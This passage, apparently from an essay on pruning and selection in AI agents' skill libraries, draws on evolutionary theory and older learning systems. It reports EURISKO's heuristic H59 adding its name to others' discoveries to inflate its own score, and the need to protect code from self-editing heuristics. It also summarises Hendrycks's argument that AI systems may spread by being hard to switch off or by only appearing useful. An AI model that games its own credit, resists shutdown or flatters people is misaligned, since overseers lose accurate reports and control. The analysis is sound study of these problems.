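The second factor is decay. Δt is the number of steps since the last retrieval, and H is the routine's half-life, the point at which this factor falls to one half. It grows with use:

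H = 30 + 15 ln(1 + n)

The third factor is a penalty for failure. K is the number of times a check has found that the routine failed, and γ sets how severe the penalty is.

After ranking the routines, the system finds the sharpest bend in the curve of scores and deletes every routine beyond it. If the score at the bend is above average, the system enlarges the library instead.

Frequent use can offset failures if γ is low enough. With γ = 0.5, and ignoring decay and the bonus, a routine with 50 uses and two failures scores ln(51) / 2 = 1.97. A routine with three uses and no failures scores ln(4) = 1.39, so the system would delete it first. With γ = 1, the value Mi and colleagues used, the first routine scores only 1.31, so the system would delete that one first. If the second routine is new enough to get the bonus, it scores 2.39 and outranks the first at either value of γ.

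It isn't obvious which routine should rank higher, because two failures in 50 uses is a good record and three successes prove very little. The formula's weakness is that it penalises the number of failures, not the rate. With γ = 1, a routine with two failures needs 63 uses to match a flawless one with three uses, and with γ = 0.5 it needs only 15. It can get those uses just by being retrieved more often.

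A separate rule deletes any routine on its third failure. Mi and colleagues argue that this rule is very unlikely to delete a routine wrongly, because the checker would have to be wrong three times. But their algorithm never resets the count, so a routine in constant use will eventually reach three. A routine that the agent uses daily, with a 2% failure rate, will last about 150 days on average. Leaving decay aside, one used monthly, with a 50% failure rate, will last six months on average.

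The number of strikes also depends on a lenient checker. Another model reviews the action log and the final screen, and is told to assume success unless the screen clearly shows otherwise. An agent that typed the wrong total into the right box would probably pass.

Mi and colleagues work out how much this matters. In their model, the ratio of bad to good routines in the library eventually settles at

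(odds that a new routine is bad) × (rate of rejecting good routines / rate of rejecting bad ones)

If 40% of new routines are bad, and the checker rejects 60% of bad routines and 10% of good ones, the library ends up 90% good. A checker that rejects both kinds equally often leaves it 60% good, the same as with no deletion. Leniency is therefore not a problem in itself, since it lowers both rates. However, the model uses average rates, and the checker cannot reject a routine for an error that never shows up on the final screen.

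The agent also has a small probability of ignoring the stored routine and attempting the task from scratch. If the new attempt succeeds in fewer actions, it overwrites the old routine. This lets the agent replace a clumsy method that happens to work, even one it uses often.

### The case for a smaller library

Deleting cases often does little harm and sometimes helps. With the strict evaluator and both deletion rules, EHRAgent was about four points more accurate with 248 cases than with 1,012. The CIC-IoT Agent did as well with 82 cases as with 860, although 82 was fewer than it had started with. Xiong and colleagues also limited EHRAgent to 100 cases by removing the one with the lowest average score whenever the library exceeded the limit. It still did better than with 100 fixed cases.

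Deleting unused cases may be especially helpful when the kind of task changes. When the researchers sorted the tasks into three groups and gave EHRAgent one group after another, it did better with both rules than with the outcome rule alone.

Mi and colleagues report a much bigger effect. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, their agent succeeded 66.4% of the time with the full system, 39.2% without pruning, and 41.0% with no memory at all. Removing any one of three other parts of the system also cut success to between 29.7% and 40.1%. It would be surprising if a memory that lacked any one of four parts were no better than none, so the 27-point difference is probably an unreliable measure of what pruning adds. The agent also repeated the same types of task several times, which suits a rule that favours recent and frequent use.

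Chauhan and colleagues found gains of 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings, with about 30% fewer stored entries. Their agent runs a "sleep cycle" every ten tasks and whenever its failure rate jumps. In each cycle, it groups its recent failures, turns each group into a short rule, and deletes the original records. The rules lose weight over time unless later experience reinforces them. One of the settings was a simulation of software repair rather than an agent working on real code. In all three, the agent wrote new rules as well as deleting records, so the gains can't be attributed to deletion alone.

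### Memories blamed for hard tasks

The same system also produced the clearest example of pruning going wrong. One of its tests used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. On one conversation, where the agent got 35% of the questions wrong anyway, the system went through 21 sleep cycles and deleted 43% of its memory. Its final score was 19.5 points below the ordinary agent's.

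Chauhan and colleagues trace the failure to their assumption that a memory involved in a failed task caused it to fail. That is often true of an outdated memory, but when the question is simply hard, the system deletes correct information. The extra sleep cycles probably made the damage worse. If each of the conversation's 154 questions counted as a task, the regular schedule would have produced only 15 cycles, and jumps in the failure rate must have triggered the rest. Deleting correct memories would cause more failures, which could trigger more deletion.

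Rules based on average outcomes have the same weakness. Suppose one routine raises success on difficult tasks from 20% to 45%, and another lowers it on easy tasks from 95% to 85%. A 50% success threshold removes the first and keeps the second. The Darwinian Memory System has a similar problem because when a whole task fails, it records a failure against every routine used, and it later avoids routines whose estimated risk is too high. Minton's formula measured how much a rule saved by comparing the program with and without it. Most of the newer rules don't make that comparison.

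### A safeguard needed once a year

Rarely used routines risk being pruned for a different reason. Suppose the invoice agent compares every supplier's bank details with a confirmed list before a company's annual bulk payment. It has done this three times without a failure.

In the Darwinian Memory System, a routine with three uses has a half-life of about 51 steps. Its score drops steeply around that point, from 99% of its original value after 41 steps to less than 1% after 61. With 50 uses, the half-life would be only 89 steps. Even if the agent took one step a day, a routine would need about five billion uses to have a half-life of a year. The bank check would be at the bottom of the ranking the next time the library filled up.

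Other rules treat the check differently. The last column of this table is for a popular routine that fails a third of the time, assuming the system detects the failures.

| Rule | Bank check, unused for a year | Popular routine that fails a third of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least recently used | Deleted when space runs out | Kept |
| Least frequently used | Deleted when space runs out | Kept |
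| Xiong and colleagues, by use | Deleted at the next check | Kept |
| Xiong and colleagues, by outcome (threshold 0.7) | Safe until its fifth use | Deleted in the long run |
| *Selm* | Kept unless a model votes it down | Kept unless a model votes it down |
| Mi and colleagues | Deleted at the next pruning | Deleted after about nine uses |

The difference arises because the first three rules and the Darwinian Memory System count a period without use against a routine, while the outcome and vote rules do not. The outcome rule would protect the bank check for five years, but it would also keep every other routine that the agent has tried fewer than five times.

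A use count also doesn't measure what a routine is worth. If a fraudster changes a supplier's details one year in ten, and the company would lose £50,000 each time, the bank check is worth £5,000 a year. A shortcut that saves ten pence and runs ten times a day is worth £365 a year. The shortcut runs 3,650 times as often but is worth less than a tenth as much. Minton's formula would rank the two correctly if someone entered the avoided loss as a saving. But in nine years out of ten, the log would record only some extra steps before the same result. A random retry that skipped the comparison would succeed in fewer actions, and the Darwinian Memory System would overwrite the safer routine with the shorter one.

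Smyth and Keane also tested a hybrid rule that could protect such a routine. It selects candidates for deletion by coverage and uses Minton's formula only to choose between them. The program again kept its full ability. In an agent library, the system would have to check whether any other routine could do the same job before deleting one, which could take a lot of computation. The rule could also protect the wrong routines. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* reports that Smyth and Keane's method is sensitive to noisy cases, perhaps because a mistaken case often resembles nothing else in the library and so looks irreplaceable.

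A less demanding option is to move unused routines to an archive instead of deleting them. The bank check would then survive the year, but it would protect the company only if the agent searched the archive before making the payment.

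## Whether this process is natural selection

Pruning removes some routines from a library and write-back makes near-copies of others, much as death and reproduction change a population of animals. Whether this counts as natural selection depends on what the term requires, and biologists and philosophers disagree. The answer affects what to expect from a library, because a rule that only deletes routines can't add anything new. If routines also leave altered copies, small advantages can add up over many rounds of copying, including advantages that nobody intended.

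### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another;
- differential fitness: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heredity: there is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much they contribute to later generations.

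The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. None of them requires genes. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, with occasional mistakes. With a chemical present that slowed copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original strand took 4.1. Scarcity isn't necessary either, since a strain of bacteria that divides faster will eventually outnumber a slower one even with unlimited food. A library with no size limit, such as Voyager's, could therefore still meet the conditions.

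Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the 1970 wording is slightly too strict, because only the trait has to be heritable, not the advantage it gives. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Similarly, a month of very varied tasks could fill a library with broadly described routines that would remain after the tasks became uniform again.

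Agent libraries easily meet the condition of variation, because a model rarely writes a procedure twice in the same words. Many of these differences are deliberate. Godfrey-Smith holds that natural selection can still work on directed changes, although it then explains less of the result.

Heredity is harder to establish. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, notes that any claim about fitness or heritability requires knowing who is whose parent. When EHRAgent retrieves four cases and saves a new one, any or none of the four may be its parents. Heredity requires only that a new routine resemble its parents more than it resembles a routine picked at random, so the copying can be inexact.

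But routines can also resemble each other because the same model writes all of them. Two invoice routines may look alike even if the model never saw one while writing the other. The biologist John Endler's definition of natural selection, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, addresses a similar problem in animals by requiring a resemblance between parents and offspring that is at least partly independent of their shared environment. SEAR's comparison of programs written with and without a library provides some evidence of such a resemblance.

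Differences in use count as differences in fitness only if use affects deletion or copying. The speed of copying also matters. Suppose two routines each produce two near-copies and then drop out of the library, and the copies do the same. If this takes one day for the first routine and its descendants but two days for the second, then after ten days the first has 1,024 descendants in the library and the second has 32. Godfrey-Smith uses a case like this to show that counting offspring is not enough. A routine with a broad description could gain this advantage by being retrieved more often.

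| Design | New variation | Heredity | Differences in survival or copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed store with deletion | None | None | Survival only |
| Plan cache | New templates after failed lookups | None, because the planner starts afresh | Survival only |
| Darwinian Memory System | Occasional fresh attempts | Little, because the fresh attempt does not start from the old routine | Survival only |
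| Voyager | New programs | Possible, when a new program copies from an old one | Copying only |
| EHRAgent with deletion | New cases | Probable | Both |
| SEAR | New skills and notes | Traceable through distinctive names | Copying, and replacement of old versions |

Voyager, EHRAgent and SEAR can meet all three conditions, and the evidence is strongest for SEAR. Even for SEAR, it is unclear which features of a skill caused later programs to reuse it.

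Despite its name, the Darwinian Memory System meets Lewontin's conditions only in part, since a routine that replaces another does not inherit its steps.

### Survival without copying

A store that only loses routines is the equivalent of what Godfrey-Smith calls culling in biology. If a disease kills animals of type B faster than animals of type A, and none of them reproduces, type A becomes a larger share of the population. Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection cover differences in survival as well as reproduction, so culling might qualify, but heredity would play no part in it.

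Godfrey-Smith concludes that culling is part of natural selection but not enough on its own. He accepts that this is partly a decision about where to draw a boundary, and warns against drawing it too sharply. In most species generations overlap, so there is no obvious moment to check whether the survivors have reproduced.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle have argued that selection can also act through persistence. Their examples are systems that fit the usual definition poorly. Bouchard discusses Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares. The grove is a single organism that spreads by sending up new stems from its roots. Doolittle applies the idea to Gaia, the Earth's life and environment taken as one system, which has no rivals or offspring.

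*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes two main types of selection through persistence. In selection by survival, some members of a group outlast others. In sequential selection, a single system passes through one arrangement after another and stays longest in the stable ones.

Doolittle has also argued that a pattern can persist while the things that produce it are replaced, as a song can last longer than its singers. The nitrogen cycle, for example, has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed greatly.

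Bad routines can persist in a similar way when a model keeps reinventing them, as seems to have happened with the skills that *Selm* retired. If the model writes each new routine without drawing on any earlier one, deleting routines can't stop the pattern from returning.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey takes a narrower view of what counts as Darwinian. Language models improve as their developers retrain them, and each version keeps much of what came before. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on changes they acquire during life. By that standard, a routine that a model repeatedly edits in place would not be evolving by natural selection, however much it improved.

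### Accumulating improvements

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes conditions that are wider than Lewontin's but still exclude simple sorting. They apply to anything whose features can change, including a single object:

- its features vary randomly over time;
- some states last longer than others;
- the variation is not so fast that the object loses its gains as quickly as it makes them.

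Arthur calls the result cumulative selection and recovers Lewontin's conditions as the special case in which the changing object is a population.

A combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each illustrates the idea. If someone tries one combination per second and all the wheels have to be right at once, the expected wait is about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays in place once it is right, the wait is about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in a fixed order. This reduction requires only one lock and no copying.

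A fixed store with deletion does not meet these conditions. Arthur compares this kind of process to pouring beads through finer and finer sieves. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but the finest sieve alone would have given the same result. Weathering sorts granite in much the same way, dissolving the feldspar and mica and leaving quartz sand. Doolittle's selection by survival is also a sieve in its simplest form, although Arthur accepts that it can become cumulative if the survivors keep changing.

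Arthur does not discuss agent libraries, but the Darwinian Memory System seems to fit these conditions better than Lewontin's. The library as a whole resembles the lock. Each stored routine corresponds to a wheel, and a fresh attempt to a spin. Suppose the library covers 20 small tasks, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of finding the best method. Finding all 20 methods in the same round would take about 10²⁰ rounds on average. If the library keeps each one as the agent finds it, about 35 rounds are enough. The routines do not reproduce, yet the library accumulates shorter ways of doing things. (Some may be shorter because they leave out a safeguard.)

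The limit on the rate of variation may also help explain why repeated rewriting did so much damage in the puzzle experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues. If each rewrite is as likely to remove a correct step as to add one, improvements can't build up. Updating in larger batches reduced the damage, which is consistent with this explanation. But larger batches also gave the model more evidence for each lesson, so the slower rate of change may not have been the reason.

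Arthur's conditions are broad enough to include the ordinary training of a neural network, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps that shrink as the errors do. Arthur acknowledges that the conditions may be too broad. A library that meets them can accumulate changes, but its routines need not be much like organisms.

### The Price equation

The Price equation makes it possible to measure selection without settling most of these disputes. For any feature z of the routines in a library,

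change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here w is a routine's number of successors divided by the average number, and Δz is the average difference in z between a routine and its successors. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if routines with higher values of z tend to leave more successors. E is the average over the original routines. The covariance term measures the effect of differences in the number of successors, and the other term measures changes during copying.

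Suppose A, B, C and D from the toy library leave 0, 1, 2 and 1 successors, all exact copies. The average number of successors is 1, so w equals the number of successors.

| Routine | Successors | Success rate | Kinds of task matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Average before copying | | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Average after copying | | 0.625 | 2.5 |

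For success, the covariance is

(0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 − 0.70 = −0.075

For breadth, it is

(0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 3) / 4 − 2.0 = +0.5

Because the copies are exact, the copying term is zero in both cases. The library has become broader and less successful.

Now suppose a model refines every successor, raising each one's success rate by 0.1. The covariance is still −0.075, but the copying term is +0.1, so average success rises to 0.725. A developer who looked only at the average would see the library improving, even though the better routines were leaving fewer successors.

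A population can also meet Lewontin's conditions without its average changing. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer people have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to be poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel, so average wealth stays the same. In the toy library, if A, B, C and D left 2, 1, 1 and 0 successors, exact copying would raise average success from 0.70 to 0.80. If each copy were instead 0.1 less successful than its original, the library would still meet Lewontin's conditions, but average success would stay at 0.70.

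The equation works the same way if a routine's successor is the routine itself, still in the library. If the system keeps C and D and deletes A and B, average success falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and average breadth rises from 2 to 3. Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, uses the equation to argue for extending natural selection to evolution without reproduction. But being able to calculate a covariance doesn't settle what "selection" should mean. Culling also has a practical limit, since average breadth can't rise above 3 unless the agent writes or edits a routine.

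### Selection of low success, selection for breadth

Success and breadth both covary with the number of successors, but they need not both affect it. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction in 1984, using a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes, in which the smallest balls all happen to be green. Shaking the toy sends the green balls to the bottom. There is selection of green balls, because they get through, but selection for small size, because size, not colour, lets them through.

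In the toy library, C and D have both broad descriptions and low success rates, so comparing routines of equal breadth helps to separate the two features. The less successful routine left one more successor than the other in the narrow pair, but one fewer in the broad pair. These differences cancel, so success has no overall relationship with the number of successors once breadth is taken into account. Broad routines left 1.5 successors on average and narrow ones 0.5, and this difference accounts for the whole fall in success.

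If breadth was the cause, there was selection for breadth, and selection of low success only because it accompanied breadth. A rule that treated broad and narrow routines equally would then remove the bias. Nothing in these numbers suggests that the system favours bad procedures as such.

The Price equation can't establish what caused a covariance between a feature and reproduction, because chance can produce the same covariance. Two equally good routines in an urn model can end up with very different shares of the uses. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested splitting each individual's number of offspring into an expected number and a deviation from it, and treating only the deviations as chance. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can also leave the expected number of offspring by accident. He therefore also requires that differences in the feature be partly responsible for differences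 in reproduction. A developer can test this in a library by changing a routine's description but not its procedure, which is much easier than changing one trait of a wild animal.

### Paradigm and marginal cases

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A Darwinian population is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. In paradigm cases, selection can build complex adaptations because the population has features such as reliable copying, small changes that usually have small effects, and reproductive success that depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck. Marginal cases have only some of these features.

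Most agent libraries probably meet several of these conditions only marginally. Copying ranges from near-exact reuse of code to summaries that lose the point of the original. A model can replace a whole procedure in one edit, and merging gives one routine several parents. Mixed ancestry does not rule out natural selection, since bacteria also take up genes from unrelated neighbours, but it makes lines of descent harder to follow. Credit for easy tasks is another problem, because it makes a routine's survival depend on the tasks it happens to be used for as well as on its own features.

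*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm populations. Libraries come closer to the paradigm in this respect, because their routines often compete directly. A routine that takes a place in the prompt keeps another out and reduces the other's chances of passing anything on.

### Selfishness and domestication

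Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that whole AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Like Bourrat, he does not consider reproduction essential, and he treats similarity between successive versions as enough for heredity.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend this. For example, a company with two AI systems is more likely to keep the one it can't switch off without seriously disrupting daily operations than the one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks adds that a system can also spread by only appearing useful, for example by telling people what they want to hear.

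Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. If breeders let only gentle dogs reproduce, there is variation, heredity and differential reproduction, and the dogs become gentler. They therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which people control reproduction. Domestication can also produce dangerous animals, such as fighting dogs, but the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and selfishness is not the default.

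Hendrycks anticipates this objection, arguing that developers under competitive pressure may select whatever performs best, even if they would prefer something safer, so their choices can resemble natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced standards. But they agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much control people will have over what gets copied.

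Both papers are about whole AI systems, and applying their arguments to routines inside one agent goes beyond their claims. A routine would be selfish only in the sense that one of its features helped it persist at the expense of better routines or of the agent's tasks, which requires no goals. The counterpart of Hendrycks's system that is hard to remove is a program that many other programs call, because deleting it would break them. The counterpart of appearing useful is getting a higher self-grade than the routine deserves. Neither has to make the agent worse, since many programs may call a routine because it works.

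Domestication seems a good description of a library in which people choose the admission and pruning rules and check the results. But many libraries run for long periods without anyone checking individual routines, so house cats may be a closer comparison than dogs. People feed and live with cats, but most cats choose their own mates, so Boudry and Friederich consider them only partly domesticated.

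Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can act only on "external and visible characters", and they mention that plant breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident because they understood little about how the plants' genes worked. A pruning rule is limited in the same way because it acts on stored counts and scores. If developers want useful routines but delete those with low use counts, they may be selecting for broad descriptions.

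In some libraries, the breeder is a language model. In *Selm*, for instance, a model votes on the library's skills. This selection is directed, as Boudry and Friederich require, but it is only as good as the model's judgement. When the same model writes a mistaken routine and then approves it, the selection is still directed but does not serve the developer's interest. The comparison with domestication is therefore more reassuring when an independent test determines which routines stay, as in Xiong and colleagues' strict filter.

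Developers also select whole agents, and this can counteract selection within a library. Lewontin describes similar conflicts in moulds. In *Neurospora*, a defective kind of mitochondrion can take over within a cell, apparently by suppressing the normal kind. In *Aspergillus*, a defective particle also spreads within cells, but cells containing only the defective kind die, which prevents it from taking over completely. A bad routine could likewise spread within a library until the agent performed so poorly that its developer cleared the library or switched to another agent.

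This check works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the library. A developer who saw only GPT-5.6-sol's score with its own library in SEAR would have had no reason to suspect that the agent did better without one.

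## Older learning systems in which rules gained credit without being useful

The records of a modern skill library rarely show which feature of a routine made it last. Some older learning programs are easier to study because their rules were short and their designers wrote down exactly how each rule earned credit. In several of these programs, researchers found rules or pieces of code that persisted without helping, and at least partly explained why.

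### EURISKO and the rule that credited itself

EURISKO was a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. It explored a subject by modifying concepts and testing the results. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this process, such as "if a concept has no known examples, look for some". Its best-known successes were fleets of imaginary ships that won national tournaments of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reviewed the program's work every morning, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

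EURISKO (Lenat, 1983) stored every concept as a unit with labelled slots. These included Worth, a score between 0 and 1,000, and MyCreator, which named the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had created it. For a weapon called the energy gun, EURISKO kept two scores, both starting at 500. One measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and it fell to 100 as ships carrying the gun lost simulated battles. The other measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's own research, and it fell to 400 after attempts to find analogies with other weapons failed.

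Heuristics were units too, so they had their own Worth scores, and one heuristic could edit another. When several heuristics applied to a task, EURISKO preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal. A log saved from a March 1981 run (Lenat, 1981) shows other effects of the score. When a heuristic named H1 proposed a task, it set the task's priority to the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the concept involved. H1's Worth also raised or lowered the Worth of the conjectures it made. Another heuristic, H2, looked for creators whose products had led to no results, and deleted any of those creators whose Worth had fallen to 175 or below.

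H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created for itself. Its Worth quickly reached 999, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its score rose along with those of the heuristics that had found the conjecture.

Lenat doesn't explain how H59 arose, but the log shows that the instruction to credit H1 for a task was part of H1's own code, which EURISKO could edit like any other code. During the run, EURISKO made a new version of H1 by changing one mention of "H1" in the same block of instructions to "H1-1". A few edits to instructions like these may have been enough to produce a rule that took credit for the work of others.

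Preventing this was difficult because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program in a protected layer that the rest could not modify.

Another faulty heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic as one of the first, which solved the problem. The same process had produced both this rule and H59, but only H59 raised its own score and needed a person to step in.

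The story of H59 comes from Lenat, who designed the system. He gives it one paragraph, with no figures for how many conjectures H59 added its name to or how long it lasted. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, tells much the same story, but he had interviewed Lenat, so his version is not independent evidence. Johnson also mentions heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly. A library that ranked its routines by use count would put such a rule at the top.

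Other people can now examine EURISKO. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding the code in 2023 in an archive of Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another user has since run EURISKO almost unchanged. New runs could show how readily self-crediting rules appear, even if nobody recovers H59.

EURISKO dealt better with a rule that was too broad. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it really was. EURISKO made a new version of the heuristic H12 by replacing an "and" in the quick test with an "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often than the original, but passed the slower test no more often. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version, and wrote several rules to prevent similar changes. In an agent library that counts retrievals,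 passing the quick test alone would raise a routine's use count.

### Broad rules in classifier systems

Broad rules were a more serious problem in learning classifier systems, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s. A classifier system holds a population of if-then rules. In the traditional kind, every rule has a strength, which is roughly the average reward the system receives when it takes the action the rule recommends. Stronger rules have more influence on what the system does. They also produce more offspring, because a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates strong rules to make new ones, which replace weak ones.

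Suppose the system encounters two states, X and Y, equally often. Action 1 earns a reward of 100 in X and 0 in Y. Action 0 earns 0 in X and 20 in Y.

| Rule | Strength | Average error in predicting the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In X, take action 1 | 100 | 0 |
| In Y, take action 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always take action 1 | 50 | 50 |

In Y, the last two rules disagree, and the wrong one wins because its strength is 50 and the correct one's is 20. The system then earns an average of 50 per step instead of the 60 it could earn. If the genetic algorithm picks parents in proportion to strength, it picks the wrong rule 29% of the time and the correct rule for Y 12% of the time, so the correct rule will probably die out.

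The wrong rule gets all its strength from X, where the system doesn't need it because the first rule already recommends action 1. Systems that update every rule recommending the chosen action still credit the wrong rule for the success. The same mistake occurs in agent libraries when every routine the agent can see gets credit. Adding a correct rule can even raise the wrong rule's average. If the correct rule decides half of the cases in Y, the wrong rule is responsible for fewer failures, and its average rises from 50 to 67.

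Tim Kovacs analysed when this happens. A rule is overgeneral if it is right in some states and wrong in others, and a strong overgeneral is one that is stronger than a correct rule in a state where the overgeneral is wrong. Kovacs, Martin and Spears, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, call such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and show that they depend on the reward function. In the example, if f is the share of steps spent in X, the wrong rule beats the correct rule for Y when

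f × (reward for being right in X) > reward for being right in Y

With f at one half, the wrong rule can win only if the reward for being right in X is more than twice the reward for being right in Y. If both rewards were 100, the wrong rule could never win, however common X was, because its average would always be below 100. For a broad but bad rule to become strong, the rewards for correct actions must therefore also differ between states, which *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* calls a bias in the reward function.

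*Strength or Accuracy* shows that rewarding every correct action equally doesn't solve the problem for tasks with many steps. The system passes reward back from the final step to the earlier ones, usually reducing it each time. If the last correct step is worth 100 and each step before it is worth 70% of the next, the correct step two places earlier is worth 49. A rule that was right on the last step and worthless two steps earlier would average 50, just enough to beat the correct rule for the earlier step.

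The same arithmetic applies to success rates in an agent library. Even if every success counts as 1, differences in task difficulty bias the rates without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent uses a broad routine equally often on easy and hard tasks, and it succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Its success rate is 47.5%. A specialised routine that succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks looks much worse, although it is the only one that solves any of them.

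Comparing each reward with the average for the same kind of task, as Sun and colleagues do in their medical skill library, can remove the bias. Suppose the classifier system always takes action 1 in X and tries both actions equally often in Y, and the average reward is 100 in X and 10 in Y. The correct rule for Y now scores 10 above average. The wrong rule scores average in X and 10 below average in Y, so it ranks lower. This works only if the system treats X and Y as different kinds of task. Otherwise, the wrong rule keeps its advantage.

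### How XCS made breadth depend on accuracy

Stewart Wilson's solution, in a 1995 system called XCS, was to stop treating strength as fitness. Each rule in XCS predicts the reward for its action and keeps a running average of its error, ε. In the usual formula, the rule's accuracy is

κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν

where ε₀ is the largest error the system tolerates. With typical settings (α = 0.1, ν = 5, and a tolerance of 1 when rewards go up to 100), the rule that always takes action 1 has an accuracy of about 3 in 10 billion. The correct rule for Y has an accuracy of 1, because it predicts a reward of 20 and gets it. A rule's fitness depends on its share of the total accuracy among rules that recommend the same action in the same state, so the larger rewards available in X no longer count against the rule for Y.

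XCS still chooses actions by predicted reward and uses accuracy only for reproduction. A rule that correctly predicts a reward of 0 for action 1 in Y is therefore as fit as one that correctly predicts 100 in X. The system needs the first kind of rule because without it, the only prediction for action 1 in Y would be the overgeneral rule's 50, and the system would keep choosing the wrong action.

Wilson also gave an advantage to rules that match often. In the later standard version of XCS, a rule can reproduce only when it matches the current state and recommends the chosen action, but the system deletes rules from the whole population. Suppose situation X comes in two versions that differ in an irrelevant detail. A rule that covers both has twice as many opportunities to reproduce as a rule that covers one, at about the same risk of deletion, so it spreads if the two rules are equally accurate.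 If the broader rule also covers situation Y, its predictions become inaccurate, and it loses more from low fitness than it gains from the extra opportunities.

In the toy library, routines with broad descriptions got more use however badly they worked. XCS gives broad rules a similar advantage, but only if they are accurate. This favours rules that are as general as they can be without becoming inaccurate, and XCS later solved several standard test problems optimally.

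However, *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* shows that XCS can give overgeneral rules high fitness when rewards are noisier in some states than in others. Suppose action 0 earns a reward of either 0 or 40 at random in one state and always earns 30 in another. A rule for the first state alone correctly predicts an average of 20, but is off by 20 every time. A rule that covers both states predicts 25, which is the wrong average for each, yet its average error is only 12.5. XCS would favour the second rule. An agent library that judged routines by how predictable their results were could likewise penalise a good routine because its task was unpredictable, such as reading poor scans.

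### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming selects among whole programs. The system starts with random programs, tests them, and produces a new generation from the best scorers, mostly by crossover, which replaces a random piece of one program with a random piece of another. Researchers repeatedly found that programs kept growing long after their scores had stopped improving. Much of the added code had no effect, such as a long expression multiplied by zero or a branch whose condition was never true. Researchers usually call such code introns, after the stretches of a gene that cells remove before making a protein.

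One explanation is that this code protects the program around it. Crossover usually damages a working program, but it does no harm if it happens to replace a piece that does nothing. In 1995, Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf expressed this as a formula:

expected share of the next generation ∝ score × (1 − p × d × E/L)

Here p is the probability of crossover, d is the probability that a cut in working code does damage, E is the length of the working code, and L is the total length. Suppose p = 0.9 and d = 0.75. A program with 20 instructions, all of them working, survives undamaged 33% of the time. Adding 60 useless instructions raises this to 83%, so the longer program leaves about 2.6 times as many intact descendants, even though both programs have the same score. Doubling the length to 160 instructions would raise survival only to 92%, so each addition brings a smaller advantage.

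If this explanation is right, effect-free code is self-perpetuating in the strict sense. It contributes nothing to the task and lasts because it helps its own line of descent survive. But there are at least four rival explanations for why programs grow.

Walter Tackett proposed that useless code hitchhikes, spreading because it sits beside useful code. In Sober's terms, there is selection of the useless code but selection for its neighbour. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out that far more long programs than short ones achieve any given score, because there are endless ways to add code that changes nothing. Once improvements become rare, a population therefore tends to drift towards longer programs with the same score.

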